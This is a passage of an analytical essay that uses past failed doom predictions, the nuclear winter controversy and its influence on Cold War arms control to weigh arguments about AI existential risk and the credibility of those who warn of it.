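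Pollution is harder to classify. Landau-Taylor says that industry solved the problem through its normal operation, but he also reports that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s. Science Feedback's *Scientists didn’t announce impending environmental catastrophes every decade since the 1970s* says that early warnings led to regulation of acid rain, ozone loss and warming. Ridley disputes much of this. He cites a ten-year American study involving some 700 scientists that found no general decline of forests from acid rain, and he notes that the ozone hole stopped growing before the ban on the responsible chemicals took effect. Pinker, who is also critical of doomsayers, still counts the ozone hole among the problems the world has dealt with. As long as people disagree about whether a warning was exaggerated or heeded, it is a poor example of a failed prediction.

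Some predictions about global warming have plainly failed. *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (The Spectator Australia, 2026) recalls Al Gore's forecast that Arctic summer ice would be gone by 2014. But most of the warming that scientists project is still to come, and governments and companies are still working to reduce it.

Nuclear winter is a conditional prediction whose trigger has never occurred, so four decades without one are not evidence for or against the theory. Landau-Taylor partly recognises this. He attributes the loss of public interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, which made the trigger seem less likely, and he bases his case against the theory on the Kuwait fires and the 2017 wildfires. Those fires do test parts of the mechanism, with mixed results. But this is an argument about the merits of one theory, and its strength does not depend on anyone having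 predicted a famine.

Baldwin's prediction was also conditional, and the war it depended on did happen. Bombers destroyed cities, and tens of millions of people died. Baldwin had foreseen the type of destruction but overestimated its extent. This is the best case on the list for a sceptic about nuclear winter because it shows informed people overestimating what a new weapon would do to society as a whole, though it is less reassuring about the danger itself.

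The argument for AI existential risk contains both conditional and dated predictions. The title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional prediction about superhuman AI, so years of safe experience with weaker systems do not test it directly. The claim that such a system will arrive soon can fail on a known date. Landau-Taylor points out that AI researchers have expected general intelligence before and been disappointed. That record is relevant to when superhuman AI will arrive, but not to what would happen afterwards.

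### What the numbers can show

Sorting the cases changes any estimate that someone draws from them. A simple way to see this is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the next trial will succeed:

*chance of success next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)*

Here *n* is the number of trials so far and *s* is the number of successes. In this case a "success" is a predicted catastrophe that happened. The rule begins by treating every success rate *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A run of *n* failures has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so each failure makes high rates less plausible. The new average of *p*, with both integrals running from 0 to 1, is

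*∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)*

The four best-known predictions on the list are overpopulation, resource depletion, extreme warming and nuclear winter. If all four count as failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next prediction a 1/6 chance, or about 17%, of coming true. Excluding nuclear winter, which nothing has triggered, and warming, which is partly averted and partly unresolved, leaves no successes in two trials and raises the estimate to 1/4. Neither estimate gives much support to the claim that the risk is negligible.

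Neither figure is the probability of an AI catastrophe. The rule assumes that every prediction has the same unknown chance of coming true, and nobody has shown that a famine forecast and an AI forecast have anything like the same chance. The result also depends heavily on the rule's starting assumption, which gives 1/2 when there are no past predictions to count. It also depends on how someone counts the failures. Adding Baldwin's war to the two clear failures turns 1/4 into 1/5. Treating all 16 scares on Ridley's list as failures gives 1/18, although two of them, "population explosions" and "global famines", are more or less the same prediction.

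Choosing which cases to count is a well-known difficulty. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a post from about 2009 by a user called taw on the forum LessWrong, applied it to climate change. Taw argued that climate science is probably right if it is classed as mainstream science, much more doubtful if it is classed as "highly politicized science", where taw also placed nuclear winter, and almost certainly wrong if it is classed with scientific predictions of doom. Taw could find no clear way to choose between the classes. One reader replied with the example of a bear, which is both a land mammal and a predator, though most land mammals are harmless and most predators are dangerous.

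A further problem with counting extinctions is that apocalyptic forecasts, as Rode and Fischbeck (2021) observe in *Apocalypse now?*, have no prior history and are "observed only in their failure". If 1,000 planets each faced four separate dangers, and each danger had a 50% chance of killing everyone, about 62 planets would survive all four. Historians on each of these planets would find four warnings and no extinctions, and by Laplace's rule they would estimate a 1/6 chance that the next danger would kill them, although the true chance would still be 1/2. Historians on a planet that had never been in danger would find the same record.

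This objection applies only to disasters that leave no survivors, and most of the famous predictions were about less severe ones. Mass famine in the 1970s would have left billions of people alive to record it, so its absence is evidence against Ehrlich's prediction. Taw made this point in the same post, and added in the comments that a world at serious risk of nuclear extinction should also have seen smaller nuclear wars. The failed predictions that sceptics cite are therefore fairly good evidence about forecasts of mass suffering, but close to useless for judging forecasts of extinction, which Yudkowsky predicts.

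### Alexander's reply, and the demand for better evidence

In 2024, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to arguments from past false alarms, in particular the claim that fears about AI are wrong because people were once wrong to fear coffee. He compared this to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because someone was wrong to say that halibut are not fish. A single false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everyone already knew.

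Alexander then considers a more generous reading, in which the example is meant to remind people of many other false alarms. But people have also taken many dangers too lightly, such as tobacco and lead in petrol. To draw a conclusion about AI from the false alarms, a sceptic would have to show that they outnumber the underestimated dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done so. He is also wary of examples picked to suit a case. If someone searches a hundred aspects of a war for Russian strengths and reports that Russia has good tanks, the listener learns almost nothing about who will win. He admits that his own side does the same when it cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen.

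Pandemics show how the inference can go wrong. In 2012 Ridley reviewed the alarms over SARS, bird flu and swine flu, all of which had killed far fewer people than some experts feared, and concluded that a new global pandemic was becoming less likely. The Covid-19 pandemic began eight years later and killed 7 million people in three years, according to CSIS. Ridley correctly predicted that scientists would get better at sequencing a new virus and making a vaccine, but the earlier false alarms were a bad guide to whether the next virus would spread.

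Some of this criticism does not apply to Landau-Taylor's argument. He discusses a series of predictions that he chose because they were popular and foretold the end of civilisation. Tobacco and lead never threatened that, so he can fairly leave them out. But this narrower list contains only a handful of cases, several of them untested, and if one of the predictions had come true in full, there might be no survivors to record it.

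His best reply is the more modest one that the record justifies his demand for an argument with no critical step missing, even if it does not prove that AI is safe, just as a bank asks more questions of a borrower who has defaulted before. Other sceptics think AI risk advocates have not met that standard. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book lacks the evidence its title leads readers to expect. Pessimists Archive, in *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?*, asks Yudkowsky to name the date by which he would admit that he was wrong.

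Asking for a date makes more sense when someone has predicted that a thing will happen soon than when the prediction is conditional. Nobody could have given a year by which the absence of a nuclear winter would refute TTAPS, and that was no fault in the theory. Asking for every step of the argument is fairer, but someone still has to decide how complete the argument must be before anyone acts. The case for nuclear winter is still incomplete after more than forty years, so a government that insisted on a complete one would not yet have acted.

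Acting too early can also do harm. Pinker blames false alarms for the nuclear build-up of the 1960s, which followed fears of a "missile gap" that did not exist, and for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He also worries that people who hear too many warnings will stop trying to prevent real dangers. These harms are a good reason to demand more evidence for a drastic measure than for a modest one, however accurate past predictions have been.

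The physicist Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that he followed the sceptics' reasoning for much of his life. At about 14 he read *The Cold and the Dark*, a book on the consequences of nuclear war, and he grew up thinking nuclear war was likely. In his twenties he noticed that many of the worst predictions of his childhood had not come true. He decided that pessimists often mistake "I don't know of a solution" for "there is no solution", and for decades he expected unforeseen progress to solve the AI problem too. He changed his mind because by 2023 AI had advanced greatly and he thought the problem was getting rapidly worse. He still considers the arguments on both sides weak.

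## The sceptics' argument that nuclear winter was advocacy presented as science

Landau-Taylor calls the nuclear winter modellers "activist-scientists", repeating an accusation that critics have made since the mid-1980s. They say Sagan and his colleagues wanted disarmament first and then used a weak calculation to sell it. Because the accusation is about how particular people behaved, evidence from the time can partly settle it. Critics now accuse AI risk advocates, many of whom also combine research with campaigning, of much the same thing.

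### The publicity campaign of 1983

Before going public, Sagan's team sent a draft to about fifty other scientists and then presented the results at the meeting in Cambridge, which ran from 22 to 26 April. Sagan recounted in Foreign Affairs that forty biologists met the same month to consider how the cold and darkness would affect living things. The organisers kept the press out and said they wanted to avoid sensational coverage and early leaks.

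The team then submitted two papers to Science, one on the climate and one on the biological effects. Sagan described the findings in Parade at the end of October, before either paper had appeared. The cover carried a warning that a nuclear war would instantly kill more than a billion people and that the long-term consequences "could be much worse", according to Smithsonian Magazine. The next day he told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished his findings were "only a ghost story", as Fellman reports in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*.

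In *A Note about Sources* (2017), which accompanies her New Yorker essay on the subject, the historian Jill Lepore reports that *Science* had already accepted both papers by then, though Sagan's critics did not know it. Most scientists still had to wait almost eight weeks to read the evidence for a claim that newspaper readers across the country had already seen.

Sagan gave Parade readers one reason to trust the model. He wrote that the team had used it to calculate how much large volcanic eruptions should cool the planet, and that the results, usually a fraction of a degree, agreed with measurements. This was a fair test of how the model handled fine particles high in the air, but it did not test how much smoke a burning city makes or how high the smoke rises, which scientists still dispute. Lepore judges that Sagan used only the worst-case numbers in Parade and left no room for doubt.

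The campaign also had money and professional help. Robert Scrivner of the Rockefeller Family Fund brought together foundations and scientific groups that favoured disarmament. According to Seitz, the campaign paid the public-relations firm Porter Novelli an $80,000 retainer before the April meeting, and in the 1984 fiscal year it spent more on video and advertising than on the science. His newspaper article gave no source for either claim. The spending comparison also sounds worse than it is, because research that reuses existing computer models costs little.

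### Sagan's threshold for catastrophe

In Foreign Affairs, Sagan used the theory to set a target for disarmament. He proposed that a war would cause the climatic catastrophe if it involved more than a threshold of between 500 and 2,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so they would have to scrap 89% to get down to 2,000 and 97% to get down to 500. Sagan called for a cut of more than 90%. By his reckoning, the American arsenal had crossed the threshold in about 1953 and the Soviet arsenal in about 1966.

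The figure came from the TTAPS scenarios. In one of them, 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each burned the centres of 100 cities, and the model produced severe cold even though the total yield was only 100 megatons. Dust could have a similar effect, but only with 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions at ground level, on targets such as missile silos. Sagan expected the effects to be minor below these levels and to worsen rapidly above them.

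The same scenarios show why the number of warheads is a poor measure of the danger. A few hundred bombs on cities could affect the climate more than several thousand small warheads that burrow underground before exploding. Sagan discussed both possibilities and called the threshold crude and very rough. But he also argued that prudent governments should assume a value below the bottom of the range, so he treated the uncertainty as a reason for even deeper cuts.

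Sagan treated the temperatures in a similar way. He wrote that a model that included winds might reduce the cooling by about 30%, such as from 40°C to 30°C. He left this correction out "to provide a small margin of safety", and also left out two effects that might keep the smoke in the air for longer. Adding a margin of safety to a forecast hides the best estimate from people who have to weigh one danger against another, including the many readers of Sagan who believed that large arsenals prevented war. He did state the size of the correction, so a careful reader could apply it.

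What he wrote about agreement among scientists is harder to defend. He acknowledged that nobody could know whether the worst would happen, but he also wrote that there appeared to be "no significant disagreement in the conclusions". Less than three years later, better models predicted less than half as much cooling. In January 1990 the New York Times reported that all five TTAPS scientists now acknowledged having overestimated the severity of nuclear winter. Seitz reprints the start of that report on his blog, in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016).

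### Seitz, Dyson and Crichton

Seitz, then a visiting scholar at Harvard's Center for International Affairs, attacked the theory in 1986. He accused the team of leaning towards the worst case for dozens of uncertain quantities. He also complained that the paper in Science left out 136 pages of supporting data, which the team cited only as "in preparation" and nobody had published since. Sagan had sent questionnaires to the scientists at the April meeting, and Seitz accused him of quoting the two dozen most favourable replies and refusing to release a transcript of the discussion.

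Some of the scientists he quoted were hard to dismiss as hawks. George Rathjens of MIT, who chaired the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, considered nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public in his memory. The physicist Victor Weisskopf thought the science was terrible but "perhaps the psychology is good". Freeman Dyson, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, privately called TTAPS "an absolutely atrocious piece of science". He despaired of correcting the public record, because nobody wanted to be accused of favouring nuclear war.

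Seitz collected these remarks while building a case, so they may not represent scientists in general. Dyson's remark still matters because it describes how a false consensus could form. If scientists who doubt a result keep quiet because they approve of the cause, the public hears mainly from those who believe it. Sagan had consulted such doubters. In Foreign Affairs he thanked Dyson, Rathjens, Weisskopf and the weapons physicist Edward Teller, among many others, for discussing the subject or reviewing an earlier draft, and added that they were not responsible for his conclusions.

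Michael Crichton, who wrote *Jurassic Park*, took the story to a wider audience in a 2003 lecture at the California Institute of Technology, *Aliens Cause Global Warming*. He used nuclear winter as an example of scientists selling a political conclusion through the media, and argued that the same thing was happening with climate change. An article from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, draws the same parallel and suggests that by 2100 people may wonder what the fuss over global warming was about.

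### Which of the charges hold up

Some of the accusations go further than the evidence. Seitz wrote that the team had taken its study to a closed meeting instead of putting it through ordinary peer review. But Science reviewed the papers, and later in the same article Seitz complained that a passage in the biological paper had been dropped during that review. The passage predicted a mass extinction in "almost any realistic case" of nuclear war between the superpowers, and Sagan quoted it in Foreign Affairs as if it were about to be published. Seitz was right to object, but he did not mention that the published paper still left open the possibility of human extinction.

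His most damaging claim was that research on nuclear winter had become notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity". In 1986 he attributed this to the journal Nature. In the version of the article on his blog, he attributes it to Kerry Emanuel, an MIT climate scientist writing in Nature. That makes it one expert's opinion, which carries less weight than the journal's judgement.

Seitz also compared the TTAPS calculation to 40 coin tosses that all had to come up heads, and put the odds close to those of being dealt a royal flush. The chance of 40 heads is about 1 in 1.1 trillion and that of a royal flush about 1 in 650,000, so he was wrong by a factor of 1.7 million. The comparison is also misleading because it treats each estimate as either right or wrong, when one can be a little high and another a little low, so that the errors partly cancel.

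The errors would not cancel out if the team's choices had all been biased in the same direction, as Seitz alleged. According to Sagan, though, the scenarios labelled "nominal" used the most probable values, and only those labelled "severe" used adverse ones. The largest known error came instead from using a model without oceans or winds, a limitation the team had stated openly. The criticisms that hold up are mostly about how Sagan presented the result, and they do not show that the team distorted the calculation.

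### What a motive can show

Suppose the critics were right that the team wanted disarmament before it ran the model. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives an idea of how much this should matter:

*probability after the warning = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)*

Here *p* is the probability, before any warning, that a danger is real, *a* is the chance that researchers would warn of it if it is real, and *b* is the chance that they would warn of it if it is not. Suppose *p* is 20% and *a* is 90%. If the researchers have no stake in the answer, *b* might be only 10%, and their warning raises the probability that the danger is real to 69%. If they badly want people to believe in the danger, *b* might be 60%, and the same warning raises the probability only to 27%. If they would issue the warning whatever they found, *a* equals *b* and the probability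 stays at 20%.

The numbers are invented, but they show the limits of an argument from motive. A motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it does not make the danger less likely than it was before the warning. Someone who learns that Sagan opposed nuclear weapons has a good reason to check his calculation, but not to assume that its conclusion is false. Brian Martin's *Nuclear winter: science and politics* treated the dispute as an illustration of how science and politics interact, a point that applies to the doubters as much as to the believers.

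### The doubters' interests

In 1984 Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz, three physicists who had advised the American government during the Cold War, founded a think tank called the George C. Marshall Institute. They wanted to defend the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which most American scientists opposed. As Oreskes (2015) recounts in *From nuclear winter to climate change*, the founders argued that scientists were still debating the plan and that the media therefore owed both sides equal time. They went on to challenge the evidence for nuclear winter and, later, for global warming. Her account draws on *Merchants of Doubt*, the 2010 book she wrote with Erik Conway.

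Nuclear winter was awkward for supporters of missile defence. Sagan pointed out that even optimists expected at least 5 to 30% of attacking warheads to get through. In a war that used all 18,000 warheads, 900 to 5,400 would explode, enough to reach or far exceed his threshold for nuclear winter.

Russell Seitz, who wrote the 1986 attack, was Frederick Seitz's cousin. Lepore reports that the Marshall Institute helped to fund the magazine essay he based it on. This is a reason to check his claims, just as Sagan's politics are a reason to check Sagan's, but one of the most important is correct. Better models did predict less cooling, and the best known of them came from Thompson and Schneider at a civilian research centre. Oreskes overstates the certainty of the science when she lists nuclear winter with second-hand smoke and acid rain among dangers that "were all real threats".

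The American government had mixed interests. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency helped fund research on nuclear winter, and also sponsored Goure's 1985 study, *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis*. According to Scouras and colleagues, Soviet officials cited nuclear winter to argue that even a limited nuclear war would be devastating, while Reagan cited it in favour of missile defence. They also found that dislike of the proposed policies, along with real uncertainty, led some people to doubt the science.

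Institutional interests have shaped the research ever since, according to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. Los Alamos and Livermore both design warheads, but Los Alamos found little cooling and Livermore found more. Livermore's finding is more persuasive to a sceptic than another paper from Robock and Toon, who have argued for smaller arsenals, because it goes against the laboratory's own interests.

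### The same charge against AI risk advocates

Much of the accusation also applies to AI. Hinton, Bengio and other prominent researchers have signed public warnings, and some of them press governments to act. Advocates illustrate the danger with vivid scenarios, and donors who already believe in it pay for some of the work. The Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, started with a $10 million donation from Elon Musk, who had earlier compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, a 2023 article by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, reports that his foundation supplied €3.5 million of the institute's €4 million in funding in 2021.

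Weiss-Blatt argues that Sam Altman of OpenAI talks about frightening AI to advertise how powerful his products are. Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, a critic of social media, have no AI product to advertise, but she argues that they make a career out of the panic. Her complaint about Yudkowsky and Harris is the one that resembles the case against Sagan, who gained attention and influence from his warning.

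She also objects that the advocates offer no evidence for their scenarios. This is a stronger criticism because it would matter whatever their motives were. Two of the people she quotes against the warnings, Yann LeCun and Spencer Ante, had interests too, since they worked for Meta, which develops AI and had commercial reasons to oppose a pause.

### When the people who warn also build the technology

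The comparison does not hold for the commercial interests of the people giving the warnings. The TTAPS scientists did not build nuclear weapons, and no government would have bought more warheads because they might cause a nuclear winter. Some of the most sceptical research came from the American laboratories that build the weapons. In AI, the heads of leading companies have warned of extinction while continuing to develop and sell the technology.

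Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI executives warn of catastrophe to avoid regulation. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), he contrasts them with tobacco executives, who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives draw attention to future catastrophes to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and to make it seem that only their companies can control what they have made. Critics of other industries call the result regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

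He bases this mainly on timing. He found no mention of societal collapse among the risks of AI in American government documents from 2016 or European Commission documents from 2021. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the warning about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

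The same dates fit another explanation. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so officials may have started talking about extinction because AI had suddenly become much more capable. Kayser-Bril cites no document in which an executive describes the strategy. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in secret. He also has a stake in the argument, since AlgorithmWatch works on the present harms that he thinks politicians are neglecting.

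One way to judge whether a warning is sincere is to ask whether giving it hurts the speaker's own interests. A tobacco executive who admitted that cigarettes kill would have lost customers, but an AI executive who says that the technology may become dangerously powerful may attract investors, so the statement alone is weak evidence of sincerity. Stopping work would have been stronger evidence because it would have been expensive, but Kayser-Bril observes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 kept to it.

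Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is harder to explain as marketing. He gave up his job, and his criticism was poor advertising for both Anthropic and its competitors. That is fairly good evidence that he believed what he said, but it does not show what the executives who stayed believe. An executive may also profit from a view he honestly holds. A speaker's sacrifice can help to answer a charge of bad faith, but it does not show whether the danger is real, because sincere people can be wrong.

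### An argument about credibility, and how far it reaches AI

A charge of bias against one cause can also extend to another. Supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, fund work on both nuclear war and AI. In 2022 a writer known as bean, who had spent five years at a large defence contractor, warned on the movement's online forum that mistakes about defence could ruin its credibility with experts. Bean's *EA on nuclear war and expertise* criticised a report on nuclear war by the research group Rethink Priorities.

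Some of the mistakes were small but embarrassing. The report described the plastic coating on American submarines as protection against radar rather than sonar. Others affected the conclusions. The report assumed that nearly all submarine warheads would survive a first strike, although each American submarine spends about a third of its time in port between patrols. It also placed strategic bombers on aircraft carriers, although the United States Navy has not used carrier aircraft in that role since the mid-1960s. Bean added that the movement overstated the risk of nuclear winter because it relied on flawed papers.

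The post does not mention AI, and Bean expected the problem to be unlikely in the fields where the movement is most involved, of which AI is one of the largest. The post gives only weak support to readers who infer that people who are careless about submarines may also be careless about machine learning, because many AI risk advocates work in machine learning and few have worked on submarines.

A reviewer of the original report replied that many experts had given feedback and that nobody had refused to take it seriously. The reviewer also thought the errors did little to change the main conclusions. Bean then softened the claim that experts would stop listening, saying instead that they might. Another reader thought the movement had been suitably cautious about nuclear winter, had paid for research into how serious it was, and had not based its case for reducing nuclear risk on the theory.

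The exchange became heated when someone asked about the 2022 famine study. Bean dismissed it because Robock and Toon were among its authors, accused them of being driven by ideology, and saw no reason to trust them to do science. One reader objected that Bean was attacking the people and ignoring the paper, which had ten authors and had passed peer review. Bean replied that the soot estimate was too high by a factor of at least 50, and that the models' predictions seemed to become more severe at the same rate as arsenals shrank, so the predicted disaster always stayed the same size.

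That last claim can be checked, at least roughly. In the TTAPS baseline, 10,400 explosions produced 225 million tons of smoke, or about 22,000 tons each. In Toon, Robock and Turco's 2008 estimate, 4,400 explosions produced 180 Tg of soot, or about 41,000 tonnes each. The number of explosions fell by more than half while the smoke from each one nearly doubled, so the pattern bean noticed is real.

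But another possible cause, besides bias, is the choice of targets. In the TTAPS baseline, only 20% of the explosive power fell on urban or industrial targets, whereas a war with 770 million direct casualties, as in the later estimate, must mainly hit cities. A critic can question whether that choice of targets is realistic without knowing anything about the researchers' politics.

### Paying for criticism

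On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested to Carl Shulman that even a well-meaning person has a reason to exaggerate nuclear winter, since fear of it might prevent a war. Shulman, a researcher who has advised donors in effective altruism, agreed that this was a concern. Sagan was an anti-nuclear activist, so people in the military might suspect he had chosen his assumptions to suit his cause. Shulman therefore recommended more funding for the research, and especially valued critical work that would show the theory to be wrong if it was.

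The formula above shows why this could help. The warning from the motivated researchers had raised the probability of a real danger from 20% to only 27%. Suppose a donor then pays a hostile expert to look for a fatal error. The expert would find one in 70% of the cases where there is no danger, and would wrongly claim to find one in 10% of the cases where the danger is real. The probability rises to 53% if the expert finds nothing and falls to 5% if the expert reports a fatal error. Either way, people learn much more than they did from the original warning, without having to decide whether the researchers were honest.

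It matters who chooses the critics. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also pays for research on AI risk, funded Robock and Toon's groups, which produced a series of studies on food, oceans and the economy. Donors who believe in a danger may prefer critics who find only small mistakes, and a critic who hopes for another grant may oblige them. Someone who already thinks the theory is wrong would be a better choice. Bean, who was dismayed to learn of that funding, would have been a good candidate and could have started with the alleged fiftyfold error in the soot estimates.

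## Did nuclear winter warnings help bring about arms control?

People who remember nuclear winter as a warning that worked have to show that it changed what governments did. Conn made the claim most plainly in 2016, calling fear of nuclear winter "one of the driving forces" behind the American and Russian decision to cut their arsenals. Conn gave no evidence, but the dates make the claim seem plausible. TTAPS appeared at the end of 1983. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who worked on arms control with Soviet scientists in the 1980s, writes in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (2026) that the two countries' combined stockpile peaked at about 60,000 warheads in 1986 and had fallen to about 8,000 by 2018.

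Much else happened in those years, so the order of events alone proves little. Better evidence would show that leaders knew of the theory and cited it while making decisions, and that policy then changed in a way other causes do not explain. Leaders' statements from the time also deserve more weight than their later recollections, because people tend to remember admirable reasons for their popular decisions.

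### What Reagan knew and said

American officials were studying nuclear winter before the public had heard of it. In August 1983, more than two months before Sagan's article in Parade, scientists at Livermore finished an internal study of a war with about 6,300 warheads. They estimated that smoke could block 90% or more of sunlight from reaching the ground in the Northern Hemisphere and cool continental areas by up to 30°C, but warned that several assumptions were unverified. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents, describes the study in *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024). Its earlier collection (2022) includes a Defense Nuclear Agency briefing from February 1984 that refers to "atmospheric trauma".

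In December 1984, the National Security Council gave President Reagan a summary of a National Academy of Sciences report on nuclear winter, according to Lepore's New Yorker essay *The Autumn of the Atom* (2017). The academy's panel thought that the cooling could be devastating but that the calculations were uncertain.

On 11 February 1985, Reagan brought up nuclear winter himself. He said that many reputable scientists were warning that a nuclear war would leave no victor "because we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". He then asked what a full nuclear exchange would mean, and answered "the nuclear winter". Retro Report, which makes documentaries about old news stories, includes the recording in its film on nuclear winter.

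Reagan said in a radio address in April 1982, eighteen months before the Parade article, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". He certainly knew of nuclear winter and found the idea useful, but he reached that conclusion without it, contrary to Lepore's view that nuclear winter persuaded him. The National Security Archive also quotes him calling nuclear winter "theoretically possible", a more cautious phrase than one would expect if his policy had depended on it.

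### What Gorbachev said, and when

The best evidence that the theory mattered comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985. In a September 2000 interview, published by Salon as *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what’s rotten in Russia* (2000), he said that models by Russian and American scientists had shown that a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter. He said that knowing this was "a great stimulus to us, to people of honor and morality" to act.

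Gorbachev raised nuclear winter himself, in answer to a question about the arms race. But he was speaking almost nine years after he lost power and more than fourteen years after he first proposed to abolish nuclear weapons. By then he was also running an environmental organisation, and most of the interview was about the environment. Nuclear winter connected his environmental work to the nuclear disarmament that had made him famous.

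A report of an earlier remark is harder to assess. Smithsonian Magazine, drawing on a biography of Sagan, reports that Gorbachev named Sagan as a major influence when he met Reagan in 1988. If the report is right, Gorbachev said this while still in office, although he and Reagan had signed their first arms reduction treaty the previous December. The remark may also have been partly a courtesy to his hosts' most famous scientist. Lepore adds that Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, spoke about nuclear winter at the United Nations and that Gorbachev alluded to it on another occasion.

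Gorbachev argued for disarmament in a long speech on 16 February 1987, to an audience that included many scientists, at a Moscow forum on a nuclear-free world and the survival of humanity. The Soviet government circulated the text at the United Nations as *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee* (1987). He said that the build-up of nuclear weapons had deprived the human race of its immortality. He warned of technical errors, of weapons in space and of an arms race that was using up money poor countries needed. He said that Chernobyl, the nuclear power station that had exploded the year before, was a reminder that nature could become "a deadly enemy of man". He did not mention nuclear winter, though it would have suited both his argument and his audience.

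Gorbachev also did not mention nuclear winter when two journalists from Der Spiegel asked him in 2015 why he had disarmed. In that interview, Mohr and Schepp's *If you don’t get rid of nuclear weapons, then sooner or later* (2015), he said that Chernobyl had given Soviet leaders "a rather precise idea" of what a nuclear war would do, and he called political and ethical considerations decisive. In Time's *Gorbachev Interview*, given while he was still in power, he listed what had made people think in ecological terms during the 1980s. The list included Chernobyl, acid rain, the ozone layer and shortages of fresh water, but not nuclear winter.

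These statements don't contradict the one from 2000, because a leader can have many reasons and mention different ones on different days. But they make it unlikely that nuclear winter was his main reason. If it had changed his mind, he would probably have mentioned it in the Moscow speech, which he gave in the middle of the negotiations.

### What Soviet scientists contributed

When Gorbachev spoke of Russian models, he was presumably thinking of work like Aleksandrov and Stenchikov's, who ran a nuclear winter simulation in Moscow in 1983. In a 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon complained that the two men had used an obsolete model borrowed from the United States and that Soviet researchers always took the worst smoke estimates from other people's work. The complaint about smoke was fair, because a team that borrows an estimate has not checked it. But the Moscow model included winds and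 oceans, which TTAPS lacked, so it did test whether the cooling would still occur in a more realistic atmosphere. A Soviet leader might also have believed his own scientists more readily than an American television presenter.

American intelligence analysts had questioned a recently defected Soviet scientist and thought they understood the research fairly well, but they wrote in *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, a memorandum published by The Black Vault, that Soviet leaders' private views on the subject "are not known". Scouras and colleagues recount that Leon Goure told Congress the same year that no public evidence suggested any effect on Soviet military doctrine or civil defence. Both assessments predate Gorbachev's rise to power, so neither is evidence about him.

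The Soviet government's treatment of its own citizens suggests that it valued the theory partly as propaganda. Officials promoted the theory abroad, but when the authorities arrested the doctor Vladimir Brodsky in 1985, one of the charges was that he had passed on a letter asking the Soviet Academy of Sciences to give nuclear winter more publicity. Lepore also describes protesters in Moscow who demanded that the government tell people the truth about it. This censorship makes the leaders' speeches abroad a poor guide to what they thought. They may still have believed the theory, since a government can hide a danger because it takes the danger seriously.

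Soviet scientists had a clearer influence on other parts of arms control. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, three physicists who took part, describes this influence. The central figure was Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He set up a committee of Soviet scientists that exchanged visits with the Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel chaired. Velikhov travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and became a close adviser to him soon afterwards.

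On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan was not interested. A test ban also needed a way to detect cheating, because small underground explosions can look like earthquakes. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that scientists from the two countries jointly run seismic stations around both test sites. Velikhov sought his government's approval over a weekend and signed. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July.

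In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop all American nuclear tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992, and President George H. W. Bush signed it into law that October. Four years later, negotiators in Geneva completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The treaty has still not come into force, although North Korea is the only country confirmed to have tested since 1998.

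In this case, the scientists' influence can be traced from a proposal to an approval to a vote. There is no comparable record for nuclear winter. Von Hippel and colleagues do not mention it, and neither does von Hippel in his own account of the period. He isn't denying that it had any influence, since he told Retro Report that Gorbachev "certainly has testified" that the theory made him more worried about nuclear war, but he evidently can explain how the arms race ended without it.

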